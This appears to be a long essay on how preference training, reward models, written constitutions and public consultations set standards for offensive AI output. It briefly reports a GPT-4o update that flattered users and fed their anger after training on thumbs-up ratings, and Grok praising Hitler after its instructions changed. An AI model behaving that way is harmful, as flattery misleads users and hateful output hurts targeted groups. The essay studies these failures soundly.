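Defenders of RLHF can reply that a general guideline is enough for the gravest cases, because people agree about them. Suppose group A prefers a civil reply over a death threat 99% of the time, and group B 97% of the time. The pooled figure is 98.2% with the original shares and 97.8% if the groups swap shares. If both replies are equally likely at the start, the ideal policy produces the threat only about 2% of the time in either case even at β = 1, and almost never at β = 0.1, so the company's choice between these two groups would hardly matter.

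This is a strong reply if people agree that closely. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) suggests that raters may share a common standard on questions of safety, but does not measure whether they do. Datasets made up mostly of borderline cases cannot show this either. The assumption seems safe for the clearest examples, since few raters in any country would probably prefer an unprovoked death threat.

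Agreement among raters makes the guideline firm, but it doesn't make it correct, since a unanimous pool may simply have missed a slur.

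## Reward models that keep the disagreement

A reward model that gives the undertaker joke a single score has to override either the raters who would choose it or those who wouldn't. To avoid this, some proposed methods predict how each rater or group would judge a text and decide later how to weigh those judgments. Others train several reward models, or give the language model a goal other than pleasing the average rater.

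### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the operator of a toxicity classifier choose whose judgement the classifier follows. The operator describes who should sit on a twelve-person jury, for example six women and six men, or four Black women and eight people of any background. The system picks raters from its dataset who fit the description, predicts how each would score a new comment, and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and reports the median jury's score, so a bad prediction about one or two raters has little effect. It also shows how often other juries would have decided differently.

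The predictions use a technique from recommender systems, which estimate how a viewer will rate a film. A network combines numerical summaries of the comment, the rater's groups and the individual rater. The group summaries help when the rater has rated few comments, and the individual summary captures how she differs from her groups. A film service can also use other viewers' ratings of the same film, but nobody has rated a new comment, so the network has to generalise from similar comments that have ratings.

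Gordon and colleagues used a dataset in which five people had scored each of 107,620 social media comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The system's predictions of individual jurors' scores were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier trained on combined scores. Part of this gain probably comes from learning which raters are strict. Gordon and colleagues note that earlier researchers had made a standard classifier far better at predicting individuals' scores just by shifting its scores up or down for each rater.

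The researchers then asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries. The proportion of non-White people on these juries was 2.9 times that among the dataset's raters, and the proportion of non-binary people was 31.5 times as high. Using these juries changed the classifier's decision on 14% of comments. The choice of jury therefore matters in practice, but the 14% figure doesn't measure whether the new decisions were better, since that depends on whose standard a community should follow.

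An operator can also vary the jury by subject, for example by reserving four seats for women when an article concerns women's rights. Gordon and colleagues designed the system to classify comments, but a developer could in principle use a jury's predicted verdict as the reward in RLHF.

### Different experts for different groups

Jury learning uses the same network to predict every rater's score. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) replaces that single network with a "mixture of experts", a set of smaller networks that can specialise. For each prediction, a selector chooses two or three experts based on the text, the rater and the rater's demographic details, and combines their outputs into a score. The design assumes that people with similar backgrounds often judge texts similarly.

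The researchers compared it with jury learning and four other kinds of model on five datasets. On the toxicity dataset that Gordon and colleagues had used, it predicted individual ratings better than all the other models for every demographic category. It also predicted best for most categories on the datasets of offensive Reddit comments and doctor-patient conversations.

The gains were smaller or absent elsewhere. On the politeness of emails, where raters agreed more, the new model only tied with the best competing models for gender and education. On the DICES chatbot conversations, where demographic details predicted little, a fine-tuned Llama model did better, and the new model assigned nearly all the raters to two of its experts. The advantage on toxicity also largely disappeared when the researchers averaged the predictions for each comment. The model seems more useful to developers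 who need to know how particular people would react than to those who only want the average.

Jury learning did much worse than the other models on the toxicity data, which is surprising because its inventors had reported good results on the same comments. Xu and colleagues used their own version with a different language model, so their implementation or tuning may explain some of the gap.

### Calibrating predictions to values

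A model is calibrated if events it predicts with 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. A model can be calibrated for a whole rater pool but wrong about each group in it. In the birthday example, a model that always predicts a 62% chance that a rater prefers the milder joke is calibrated for the pool, but the actual rates are 90% in group A and 20% in group B.

Parappan and Henao try to make predictions calibrated within each group. They form the groups by clustering the reasons raters give for their judgements, by using an expert list of human values, or by using demographic details. The first two methods group judgements rather than people, so one rater's judgements can fall into different groups. For example, a rater could object to the undertaker joke out of kindness to old people but defend a joke about politicians on free speech grounds.

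The model learns a numerical summary of each group and adds it to the summary of the text. For comparisons between replies, it uses a version of the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ((r(A, group) − r(B, group)) / u)

The scores now depend on the group, and a higher value of u means the group's choices are less decisive. When two scores differ by 2.2, the model predicts a 90% preference for the higher-scoring option if u is 1, but 75% if u is 2. When the task is to label single texts, training also penalises the model if its predictions for a group differ from the group's actual mix of labels.

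Parappan and Henao tested the method on Anthropic's comparisons, which other researchers had sorted into seven classes of value, such as civility and tolerance. The method picked the preferred reply 64% of the time, compared with 61% for a model that did not use the values and 63% for the best competing method. Its probabilities were also more reliable across the seven classes. The improvement was larger on 990 DICES conversations, where the groups were based on demographic details. The method scored 0.76 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.66 for a model trained only on majority labels.

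One of their findings seems to conflict with the evidence that backgrounds explain little. Dividing the DICES raters by gender reduced disagreement within groups by only 2%, but dividing them by gender, ethnicity, age, country and education reduced it by 51%. Much of that reduction may be automatic. Five attributes allow more than a hundred combinations, and only about 60 people judged each conversation, so many raters would have been alone in their group, with nobody to disagree with. A comparison with random groups of the same size would help show how much is automatic, but the study reports none for this measure. It does report one for prediction. Without the calibration step, the model scored 0.74 with real groups and 0.68 with random ones, so the groups carry some information.

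### Training for the worst-served group

A developer with these predictions must still decide what the language model should do. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, prioritizes whichever group the model serves worst. It fits a separate reward model to each group and trains the language model to raise the lowest of the groups' average rewards. The size of a group does not matter, so a company that changed its pool from 60% A to 40% A would get the same result.

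Suppose a company measures how often each group gets the joke it would have chosen. Always telling the milder joke satisfies group A 90% of the time and group B 20%. Telling each joke half the time satisfies both groups 50% of the time, and any change from there would make one of them worse off. A company that wanted to maximize the satisfaction rate of the less satisfied group would therefore choose the even split, but the share of satisfied raters in the original pool would fall from 62% to 50%.

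Using reward scores instead adds a complication because they have no natural zero. Group A's scores for the two jokes differ by 2.2 and group B's by 1.4. Without the KL penalty, the method produces the milder joke 61% of the time if the developer sets each group's preferred joke to zero, and 39% of the time if the developer sets each group's less preferred joke to zero. The groups' preferences are the same in both cases, so the developer has to justify the common scale as well as the goal.

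### Matching the split among raters

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards*, Halpern and colleagues train a small set of weighted reward models without sorting raters into groups. For any two replies, the total weight of the models that favour one should match the share of raters who prefer it. For the birthday jokes, models with 62% of the total weight should favour the milder one. The method requires data on how raters voted on each pair, but not on who they were.

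They measure the mismatch by squaring the difference between the two shares and averaging over pairs. A single reward model that puts the milder joke first counts as 100% in favour, so its error is (1 − 0.62)², or 0.144. Three equally weighted models, two of which favour the milder joke, have an error of about 0.002. Matching one pair this way is easy, but it is difficult to match thousands of pairs with the same few models.

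Halpern and colleagues proved that finding a set of reward models that matches the vote shares exactly can be computationally intractable, even for a single prompt, but that a fairly small set can come close. Halving the permitted error requires at most about twice as many models. In practice, they train one model on the vote shares, train the next on the remaining mismatch, and readjust the weights of all the models after each addition.

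The researchers built sets of eight reward models from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, using four datasets. In many cases, two to four models matched the votes on new prompts better than any single fixed ranking could, and the gains tapered off at around six models. The models in each set also ranked new replies differently, so they were not near copies.

The experiments compared several reward models with a single model that was treated as wholly for or against each reply. But an ordinary reward model can also express a 62% preference, which disappears only when a developer trains a language model heavily against it. The practical benefit of several reward models therefore depends on what happens when a developer trains a language model on each. The experiments instead had each reward model pick the best of many ready-made replies, which takes less compute.

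Halpern and colleagues suggest three ways to use the resulting language models. A developer could show the user several answers or merge them into one, choose the model that best fits the user's stated preferences, or draw a model at random for each request according to the weights. Drawing at random would preserve the variety in raters' choices, including choices the developer doesn't want. If 2% of raters picked a death threat over a civil reply, perhaps by misclicking, a set of models that matched the raters perfectly would give 2% of its weight to models that prefer the threat.

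The researchers address this by removing outliers, which are reward models that disagree with raters far more often than the best possible model does. Their guarantee offers little protection where raters are most divided, because a model counts as an outlier only if it disagrees more than twice as often as the best one. In MultiPref, one of the four datasets, raters sided with the majority 63% of the time on average, so the best possible model would disagree with them at least 37% of the time. Even a model that always sided with the minority would disagree only 63% of the time, which is less than twice 37%, so no model would count as an outlier.

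Halpern and colleagues say that matching the split may be wrong for highly contested or sensitive subjects, where a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer. The method looks better suited to choosing between two acceptable jokes than to deciding how often a chatbot should use a slur.

Matching every pair also doesn't ensure that people's favourite replies appear in the right proportions. Suppose raters split evenly on every pair among the milder joke, the sharper joke and the pun. Half of them might rank the jokes milder, pun, sharper, and half the reverse, so the pun is nobody's favourite. Or half might rank them pun, milder, sharper, and half the reverse, so the milder joke is nobody's favourite. Votes on pairs are the same in both cases, so a developer would have to ask for full rankings to tell them apart.

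### Learning from one user

A personalised reward model is designed to predict one user's preferences from that user's own choices. Few people will make thousands of comparisons, so these methods usually learn the range of preferences from many users, then use a handful of choices to estimate where a new user falls within it.

Suppose a user comes from the pool that is 60% A, and everyone has the tastes of either group A or group B. Before he chooses anything, the chance that he belongs to B is 40%. If he picks the sharper of two jokes, the chance rises to 84%, and if he does the same with a similar pair, it rises to 98%. The model can then tell him sharper jokes without being given his age or religion.

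A few choices can mislead a model about a real user, because tastes do not fall into two neat types and people sometimes contradict themselves. Halpern and colleagues also warn that personalisation can create echo chambers by giving people only the views they already like. A model that has learned that a card buyer loves black humour still has no evidence about whether the friend turning sixty does.

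### The two jokes under each method

The following table applies several of these methods to the original pool, assuming that training follows each method's goal fully.

| Method | Milder joke told | A satisfied | B satisfied | All satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, heavy training | 100% | 90% | 20% | 62% |
| Jury of six A and six B | 100% | 90% | 20% | 62% |
| Jury of four A and eight B | 0% | 10% | 80% | 38% |
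| Best worst case for either group | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Pairwise calibrated, drawn at random | 62% | 60% | 43% | 53% |
| User's group known | Varies by user | 90% | 80% | 86% |

Moving two seats from A to B reverses the median jury's decision. With six seats each, it favours the milder joke by seven votes to five, although about 17% of such juries would choose the sharper joke and another 30% would tie. With four seats for A and eight for B, it favours the sharper joke by seven votes to five. Using a jury makes the choice of voters explicit, but all users still get the same joke.

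Value calibration and the mixture of experts could both supply predictions for the last row, but only if somebody tells the system which group applies. Parappan and Henao suggest asking users for their reasons, letting them select values from a list, or using personal details where ethical.

### Costs, small groups and stereotypes

Pairwise calibration needs several raters for each comparison, because a single vote can only give a share of 0% or 100%. A company that can afford 100,000 judgements could cover 100,000 comparisons with one rater each or 20,000 with five. OpenAI mostly used one rater per comparison for InstructGPT. Even five votes give only a rough estimate. If 62% of all raters prefer the milder joke, the share among five of them will typically be off by about 22 percentage points.

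These errors tend to cancel out over a large dataset. Some developers could start cheaply by keeping the minority votes they now throw away. Jury learning also needs fewer raters per item, since it models each rater from everything she has judged. But it requires the company to record who gave each judgement and, for juries based on group membership, to ask raters a few questions about themselves.

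Small groups are harder to represent. A dataset may have many toxicity ratings overall but only a few non-binary raters to fill a jury seat, so Gordon and colleagues' interface blocks juries that require more people from a group than the dataset can supply. Xu and colleagues' model also did better where it had more data. The toxicity dataset averaged 213 judgements for each combination of demographic details, compared with 44 for politeness.

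Xu and colleagues tried to fill such gaps by asking four language models to rate texts as a person with a given background would. The best, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, predicted toxicity ratings with an average error of 0.93 points, slightly better than the 1.05 from always guessing the average. For politeness and the doctors' conversations, always guessing the average would have been more accurate than using the model. Adding these artificial ratings to the training data helped with offensiveness and chatbot safety but not with the doctors' conversations. No way of adding them helped consistently.

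Artificial raters could also replace a small group's views with a language model's approximation of them. Lai and colleagues cite research in which language models given varied personas still produced less varied answers than people do. Xu and colleagues recommend using artificial ratings sparingly, labelling them clearly and never substituting them for the judgements of real, diverse people.

Demographic categories can stereotype even when the raters are real. A model that predicts Jewish raters will dislike the castaway joke may be right on average but wrong about the Jewish user who asked for it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their design could reduce people to their identities and doesn't explicitly represent combinations such as older Black women. Gordon and colleagues respond to this concern by modelling individuals and showing how each juror compares with the rest of her group.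 Grouping judgements by the reasons raters give needs no demographic details at all, but raters have to write those reasons and researchers have to interpret them.

All of these methods still require someone to choose whose preferences count. The operator picks the jury, the developer defines the groups used to measure the worst case, and a company that matches the split among its raters has already decided whom to hire. Gordon and colleagues reply that ordinary training involves the same choice but leaves it unstated, and that people can at least dispute an explicit jury.

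This is a good reply to the claim that majority voting is neutral, but it is less reassuring when an operator wants a particular answer. The jury system can find the smallest change in membership that would reverse a decision. This helps a careful operator see how fragile the decision is, but a careless or dishonest one could use it to get the verdict they wanted. Publishing the jury and the reasons for choosing it would make such misuse easier to detect.

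### Use in deployed models

No developer is known to have trained a deployed chatbot with any of these methods. According to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford AI researchers develop new algorithm for more inclusive content moderation* (2022), the inventors of jury learning hoped to deploy it soon on platforms such as Reddit and Discord, but that does not show that either company adopted it. The prominent projects that keep only one verdict per comparison cannot have used pairwise calibration. Developers publish so little about their current preference data that one of them could be using a related method privately.

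## Who should set the standard

Someone has to choose the jury, the groups or the weights, and so far it has usually been the developer. Other people also have a claim to decide what counts as offensive: the majority of raters or users, the people a text targets, the general public and the individual user. Legal requirements can override any of their decisions. A developer may consult all of these people, but must still decide whose judgment to follow when they disagree.

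### The majority of raters or users

When there are two possible replies, following the majority gives everyone an equal vote and satisfies the most people. The developer also doesn't have to decide whose feelings matter more. Few researchers defend majority rule as a principle for offensive text, but a developer who pools all the comparisons and trains heavily against one reward model will often get a model that roughly follows the majority.

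A company could train its model on ratings from users instead of hired raters. Users vastly outnumber raters and include many people whom no data vendor would hire. OpenAI tried a version of this in an April 2025 update to its model GPT-4o, adding a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. The updated model flattered people and encouraged their anger and doubts, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said that the new reward had weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery.

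Users' votes could set the wrong standard for insults for a similar reason. Someone who asks for a joke about the Roma and laughs at it will probably give it a thumbs-up, and no Roma reader votes on it. Even if every Roma person voted, other users would outnumber them, which is the main objection to majority rule.

### The people a text targets

The InstructGPT paper suggests giving more weight to raters from a minority group when a text affects that group. These raters are more likely to recognise an insult that others miss, and their group suffers most of the harm. ModelCitizens, by Suvarna and colleagues, compares ingroup and outgroup raters and goes further, proposing that ingroup judgements be the reference for detecting toxicity.

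The InstructGPT paper does not propose a particular weight, and the choice can decide the outcome. Suppose 100 raters compare two versions of a paragraph about a travelling fair, one that mentions "gypsies" and one that mentions "Roma families". All four Roma raters prefer the second version. Of the other 96, 60 prefer the first because the word is more familiar to them, and 36 prefer the second. With equal weights, the first version wins by 60 to 40. For a tie, each Roma rater's vote would have to count six times. At that weight, if one of the four clicked the wrong button, the first version would win by 55% to 45%. A heavier weight protects a small group better but makes the result depend more on a few individuals.

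A developer would also have to decide which groups' raters get extra weight. Most people would probably accept it for Roma raters on text about the Roma. They might be less willing to give it to devout believers on jokes about their religion, or to members of a political party on satire about its leader. Members of the same group also disagree with each other. A Jewish comedian and a Jewish reader who dislikes the castaway joke have an equal claim to speak as insiders, so giving Jewish raters extra weight does not settle which of them is right.

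Researchers have tried giving extra weight to ingroup labels mainly in toxicity classifiers, for example by letting an operator reserve jury seats for members of a group. In ModelCitizens, training on ingroup labels alone improved accuracy only slightly over training on everyone's labels. Weighting may matter more for slurs that outsiders rarely recognise, but nobody seems to have tested it in training a chatbot.

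### Rules written by the developer

A developer can write down what its model should and should not say. Written rules are easier to apply consistently than raters' intuitions, and the public can read and criticise them. The developer also knows the system best and is accountable for its behaviour. The main objection is that a private company then decides what is acceptable for hundreds of millions of people, most of whom had no say.

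DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested written rules on a chatbot called Sparrow. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) gave their raters 23 short rules, such as not making threats and not using stereotypes. The team preferred narrow rules to umbrella terms such as "toxicity", which earlier researchers had criticised as ambiguous. The team based its rules on published research about harmful language, and consulted an in-house legal expert about those on legal, financial and medical advice.

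Human raters still made the judgements. Each rater saw one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and recorded whether it had. A reward model learned to predict these judgements, and training combined its predictions with ordinary preferences between replies. After training, Sparrow broke the rule in 8% of the conversations in which raters tried to make it do so.

Glaese and colleagues acknowledge that raters sometimes disagreed about whether Sparrow had broken a rule. They also let raters skip sensitive rules to protect their well-being. But the people most hurt by racist language may also be the most likely to skip a rule about it, which would leave their judgements out of the data. The researchers intended the rules as a test of the method and warn that the set would need substantial expansion before real use.

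Anthropic went further and had a language model make the judgements about harm. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with a model they had trained on human preferences to be helpful but not to be harmless. They gave it provocative requests, then asked it to criticise its replies according to a written principle and rewrite them. If asked for the letter to keep gypsies out of the flat upstairs, such a model might write it, note that it was discriminatory, and then offer a letter about noise instead. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the model on the rewritten replies.

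The second stage resembles RLHF. The new model wrote two replies to each harmful request, and a language model chose the better one according to a principle from the list, which the researchers called a constitution. They combined these choices with human comparisons about helpfulness, but no human labels for harmfulness, to train a reward model, which they then used for reinforcement learning.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human judgements of harm. It was also less evasive and explained its objections to harmful requests. However, the researchers had told these crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, which favoured the new assistant. The comparison therefore shows that the method achieved what Anthropic wanted, but the crowdworkers might have chosen differently without that instruction.

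Bai and colleagues argue that written principles are more transparent than comparisons because anyone can read ten or so principles, but nobody can read tens of thousands of comparisons and summarise their combined effect, even when a company publishes them. They add that developers cannot avoid choosing some principles, even if they keep them hidden. *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a 2026 paper, likewise argues that a written constitution is easier for the public to understand and debate than crowdworkers' opaque choices.

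But reading the principles does not show how the judging model interprets them. The model learned what "racist" means from internet text and from earlier training on human preferences, so the people who wrote that text and gave those preferences still influence the result. To check whether language models could pick the better of two replies, the researchers used 438 pairs that Anthropic's staff had written and ranked. About half came from earlier work on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, while the rest were new and mainly tested subtler kinds of harm. A high score on this test meant agreeing with Anthropic's staff, who may have missed some of the same insults.

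Publishing the principles also leaves open who should write them. Bai and colleagues say they chose theirs in a fairly ad hoc way for research, and that a larger group of stakeholders should redevelop them and adapt them to where a model will be used.

### What the published rules cover

Since 2024, OpenAI has published a document called the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a public reference that people can use to understand, criticise and help improve the company's approach. Versions from 2025 forbid hateful content aimed at protected groups, including slurs, but allow discussion of such content. They also tell the model to treat people respectfully by default, though it may tease a user who asks for it.

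In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution that explains the reasons behind its rules. Users may ask Claude for crude language or harsh feedback. Companies that build products on Claude can change many of its defaults, but cannot make it demean users in ways those users would not want.

Both companies therefore treat rudeness a user has asked for differently from rudeness that somebody else imposes. Their rules help much less when people disagree about whether a word is an insult. Many Roma consider "gypsy" a slur, but some Romany people in Britain call themselves Gypsies, and the British census uses the word. A rule against slurs does not settle whether a model may use the word in a paragraph about a travelling fair. In training, another model or a rater usually has to interpret the rule and decide.

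A model may also fail to follow its rules. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and test constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained on a constitution follows each principle in it. A published rule is good evidence of what the developer intends, but less so of how the model behaves.

### Asking the public

A developer that doubts its own authority can ask the public to write the rules. People affected by the model can then influence it without working as raters, and they may accept rules they dislike if the process was fair. The main objection is that the organisers still choose whom to ask, how to ask them and what to do with the answers.

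Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an early experiment of this kind in 2023. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants voted on one another's statements through Polis, an online platform for finding agreement, and could then add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

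The sample matched the American adult population in age, gender, income and geography, but not necessarily in race, which the survey company did not track. The researchers admitted only people who had both read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because trials without this filter had produced a lot of poor data. The filter probably improved the answers, but it excluded people who use such systems without taking much interest in them, and people who do not use them but whom the systems may still write about.

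Before most of the voting, the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, irrelevant suggestions and statements they considered hateful or offensive, leaving 275 statements. Some moderation was necessary, but it meant the researchers applied their own standard of offensiveness in a consultation that was partly about offensiveness.

They chose among the remaining statements using a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. A statement's score was the estimated probability that a member of the first group would agree with it, multiplied by the same probability for the second group. Statements needed a score of about 0.72, so a statement that both groups liked equally needed about 85% agreement in each.

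This is more demanding than a majority vote. Suppose 95% of one group and 50% of another group half its size support a statement. Overall, 80% of people agree with it, but its score is only 0.475, so it fails. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the process a kind of majority rule. That description is too harsh where the two groups disagree, because either group can block a statement. It is more accurate for minorities scattered within a group, because ten Roma participants in a group of 330 could lower the group's agreement by only three percentage points.

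The researchers reworded the successful statements as instructions and merged similar ones, which produced 75 principles. About half of the ideas also appeared in Anthropic's constitution. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. It also described good behaviour more often than it forbade bad behaviour.

Anthropic's constitution had four principles about avoiding offence to people from non-Western or less industrialised backgrounds, and the public's had none. The researchers had offered a statement about respecting non-Western perspectives as an example at the start, but it does not appear in the public's final version. Participants may have given other rules priority rather than objected to the idea. Either way, a consultation held in one country can drop protections for people who live elsewhere.

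Some of the public's principles were also vague or conflicted with each other. One was to choose the "most acceptable" response, which gives the judging model almost no guidance. Another was to show good manners in every situation, while a third was to go along with the conversation "without filter". These last two could support opposite replies to a user who wants the undertaker joke for a birthday card. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to resolve such conflicts.

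They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models performed about equally on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. On a test of stereotypes, the public's model was less biased in all nine categories, including disability. Human raters saw little difference in helpfulness and a small difference in harm, though the paper labels the harm comparison inconsistently. The gap in harm was 22 rating points, so one model would win only about 53% of comparisons.

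On survey questions about political opinions, the public's model also matched the answers of every American political group less closely than the other model did, by two to three percentage points. The researchers think this is because it declined to give opinions more often, as the public's principles of impartiality encouraged. People may want a chatbot to behave differently from themselves, so matching their opinions is a poor test of whether a model follows their wishes.

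Applying a rule literally can also produce a result that few of its supporters intended. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the other model wrote one, but the public's model refused, probably because one of its principles favoured the "least scary" response. Participants had voted on rules without seeing how a model would apply them, and Huang and colleagues recommend showing examples in future.

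The experiment had a modest effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights, which came from this research.

### OpenAI's consultation

OpenAI asked people to judge examples instead of rules. In February 2025, its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reported on early pilot studies whose participants the company did not yet consider broadly representative. In August, its *Collective alignment* (2025) described another study, in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. They ranked four replies to each prompt and explained their choices.

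OpenAI had a language model rank the same replies according to the company's own rules, the Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about the limits of speech: political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is encouraging, but it partly depends on the model that applied the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that this model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it applied them. Its judgments might therefore match people's even where the written rule was unclear. OpenAI also chose prompts for which the ideal reply was debatable, so the figure does not measure agreement across all of ChatGPT's conversations.

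The participants were more international than Anthropic's, but about a third lived in the United States. The other 18 countries averaged about 37 participants each, too few to establish what Kenyans or Chileans think about a disputed joke. Participants also had to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the rankings into proposed changes to the rules. In one, a language model looked for patterns of disagreement and tested possible revisions. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed revisions. The automated method missed that participants would want a chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. The researcher recognised this, but a researcher cannot read the responses of millions of people.

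OpenAI adopted some proposals but not others. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news report, describes a change to the guidance on political content. It also reports that OpenAI turned down or postponed participants' requests for erotica and for political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI explains that participants had judged single replies, while its reviewers also had to consider wider risks such as mass manipulation.

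This is a reasonable point, since someone who likes one persuasive leaflet may not have considered the effect of a campaign sending out a million versions. It also means the consultation was advisory. OpenAI chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and decided which changes to accept, and it did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. It focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research, although disagreement is the main reason to ask whose standard should apply.

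### Letting users choose

If people disagree about what is offensive, each user could set their own standard. Users know better than a rater whether they want blunt criticism, swearing or dark jokes. Personalisation also reduces the need to impose one group's taste on everyone else. The main worry is that a personalised chatbot will confirm its user's prejudices.

In *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), Kirk, who also led the PRISM study, and three colleagues argued for limited personalisation. They said personalised models could be more useful, give people more control and serve groups whose preferences an average leaves out. They also warned of polarisation, reinforced biases, loss of privacy and profiling by group.

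Their proposal has three levels. Laws and regulations would set limits that nobody can remove, such as a ban on illegal content. Companies and other organisations would add their own restrictions, so a school could forbid swearing that a comedy website allows. Users would choose within the remaining range. Current practice is broadly similar. In its February 2025 update, OpenAI committed to customisable models and the freedom to explore ideas without arbitrary restrictions, while keeping safeguards against real harm.

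User choice works best for text that only the user will read. A man who asks a chatbot to insult his own poetry can stop whenever he likes, and nobody else has to read the insults. But if he asks for insults about his Roma neighbours, he cannot consent on their behalf, and they may suffer if he posts the insults or comes to believe them.

A personalised model may also fail to distinguish taste from prejudice. Suppose a user has chosen three cruel jokes, all about immigrants. He may like cruel jokes, or he may dislike immigrants. A model that infers the second could start adding contempt for immigrants to its answers about housing or crime. He never asked for this, and he may not notice it if he agrees with it.

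PRISM participants were divided about whether a model should reflect their values, so a company should not assume that everyone wants this. Because most people never change their settings, the default would still matter, and someone other than the user would have to choose it.

### The law and the Grok episode

Democratic legislatures answer to voters, publish their rules and allow people to challenge them in court. No developer offers all three. But laws on speech differ widely. Germany prohibits denial of the Holocaust, for example, while the American constitution protects most hateful speech from government punishment. Governments can also use speech laws to protect themselves. And most of these laws permit ordinary rudeness, so a model could comply with them and still insult its users.

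All of these problems arose in July 2025 with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI that answers questions on the social network X. On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic insinuations about people with Jewish surnames. Much of this was probably legal in the United States. The next day, a Turkish court ordered a block on some of Grok's posts because they insulted President Erdoğan, the country's founder Atatürk and religious values, not because of the antisemitism.

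xAI removed posts and apologised on 12 July. It said the cause was an update to the software around the language model, and not the model itself. For 16 hours, the update had reintroduced old instructions that made Grok imitate posts on X, including extremist ones. These instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people, to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. Musk said that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts.

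This is the company's own account, and it may be incomplete. Shortly before the posts, xAI had also told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It then removed that instruction. But the explanation is plausible, because studies of smaller models found that preference training leaves much of a model's ability to produce toxic text intact, and InstructGPT became very toxic when instructed to be. A few sentences from a developer can therefore, within hours, undo much of what raters taught a model.

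### Neutrality in government purchasing

Two weeks later, President Trump signed an executive order about the models that federal agencies buy, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). The administration argued that Americans will increasingly rely on AI for information, and that ideological bias can make that information less accurate. It blamed "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) in particular, citing a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in images, and another that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but would do so for people of other races.

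Agencies may buy only language models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate its answers in favour of dogmas such as DEI, and developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency cancels a contract because the company has not fixed a violation in reasonable time, the company pays to remove the model.

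The order could affect rules on offensive language, even though neither of its principles mentions insults or slurs and it states that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. Some people consider it basic courtesy for a chatbot to use the pronouns a transgender person has chosen, while others think this commits the chatbot to a disputed view of sex. Officials could therefore disagree about whether a rule requiring those pronouns is polite or ideological.

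A government has a legitimate interest in accurate tools, and an image that puts the wrong people in a historical scene is inaccurate whatever one thinks of DEI. Supporters can add that developers already build contested values into their models, and that the order lets them do so if they are open about it. Critics can reply that the order itself is not neutral, because it names only one ideology and its list of suspect concepts includes unconscious bias and systemic racism, which many social scientists regard as topics for research. Truth-seeking does not resolve this dispute, because whether a joke or a form of address is insulting is only partly a question of fact.

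On the day of the signing, Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) raised the concern that companies would have to weigh their decisions about content against the administration's wishes, because the government is the technology industry's biggest customer. Since most companies would rather maintain one model than two, a rule about government purchases could also change the model everyone else gets. In August, a coalition of advocacy groups cited the order against one of the administration's own suppliers, arguing that Grok's record made it unfit for government use under the order's principles.

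Anthropic's consultation gives a rough idea of what Americans thought about such questions in 2023. The statement that AI should not be trained on DEI principles was left out of the final constitution because too few participants agreed with it. The organisers' suggestion that AI should prioritise marginalised communities was left out too. The principles that were included called for AI to be as unbiased and objective as possible and to avoid racism, sexism and discrimination. Participants apparently saw no conflict between these two aims, though they might have disagreed about particular cases.

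The detailed guidance was milder than the order's title suggested. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal purchasing, issued it in December 2025 as *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Companies must at least provide their acceptable use policy, documentation of the model and a way for users to report violations, according to a summary by the legal publication Lawfare. For some uses, agencies can also ask for the model's standing instructions, its safety filters and the results of bias tests. National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages them to comply.

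The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, notes that the guidance mainly requires companies to provide information and does not prohibit any particular model. Some critics want more scrutiny. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that companies may evaluate their own models and that existing contracts receive too little attention.

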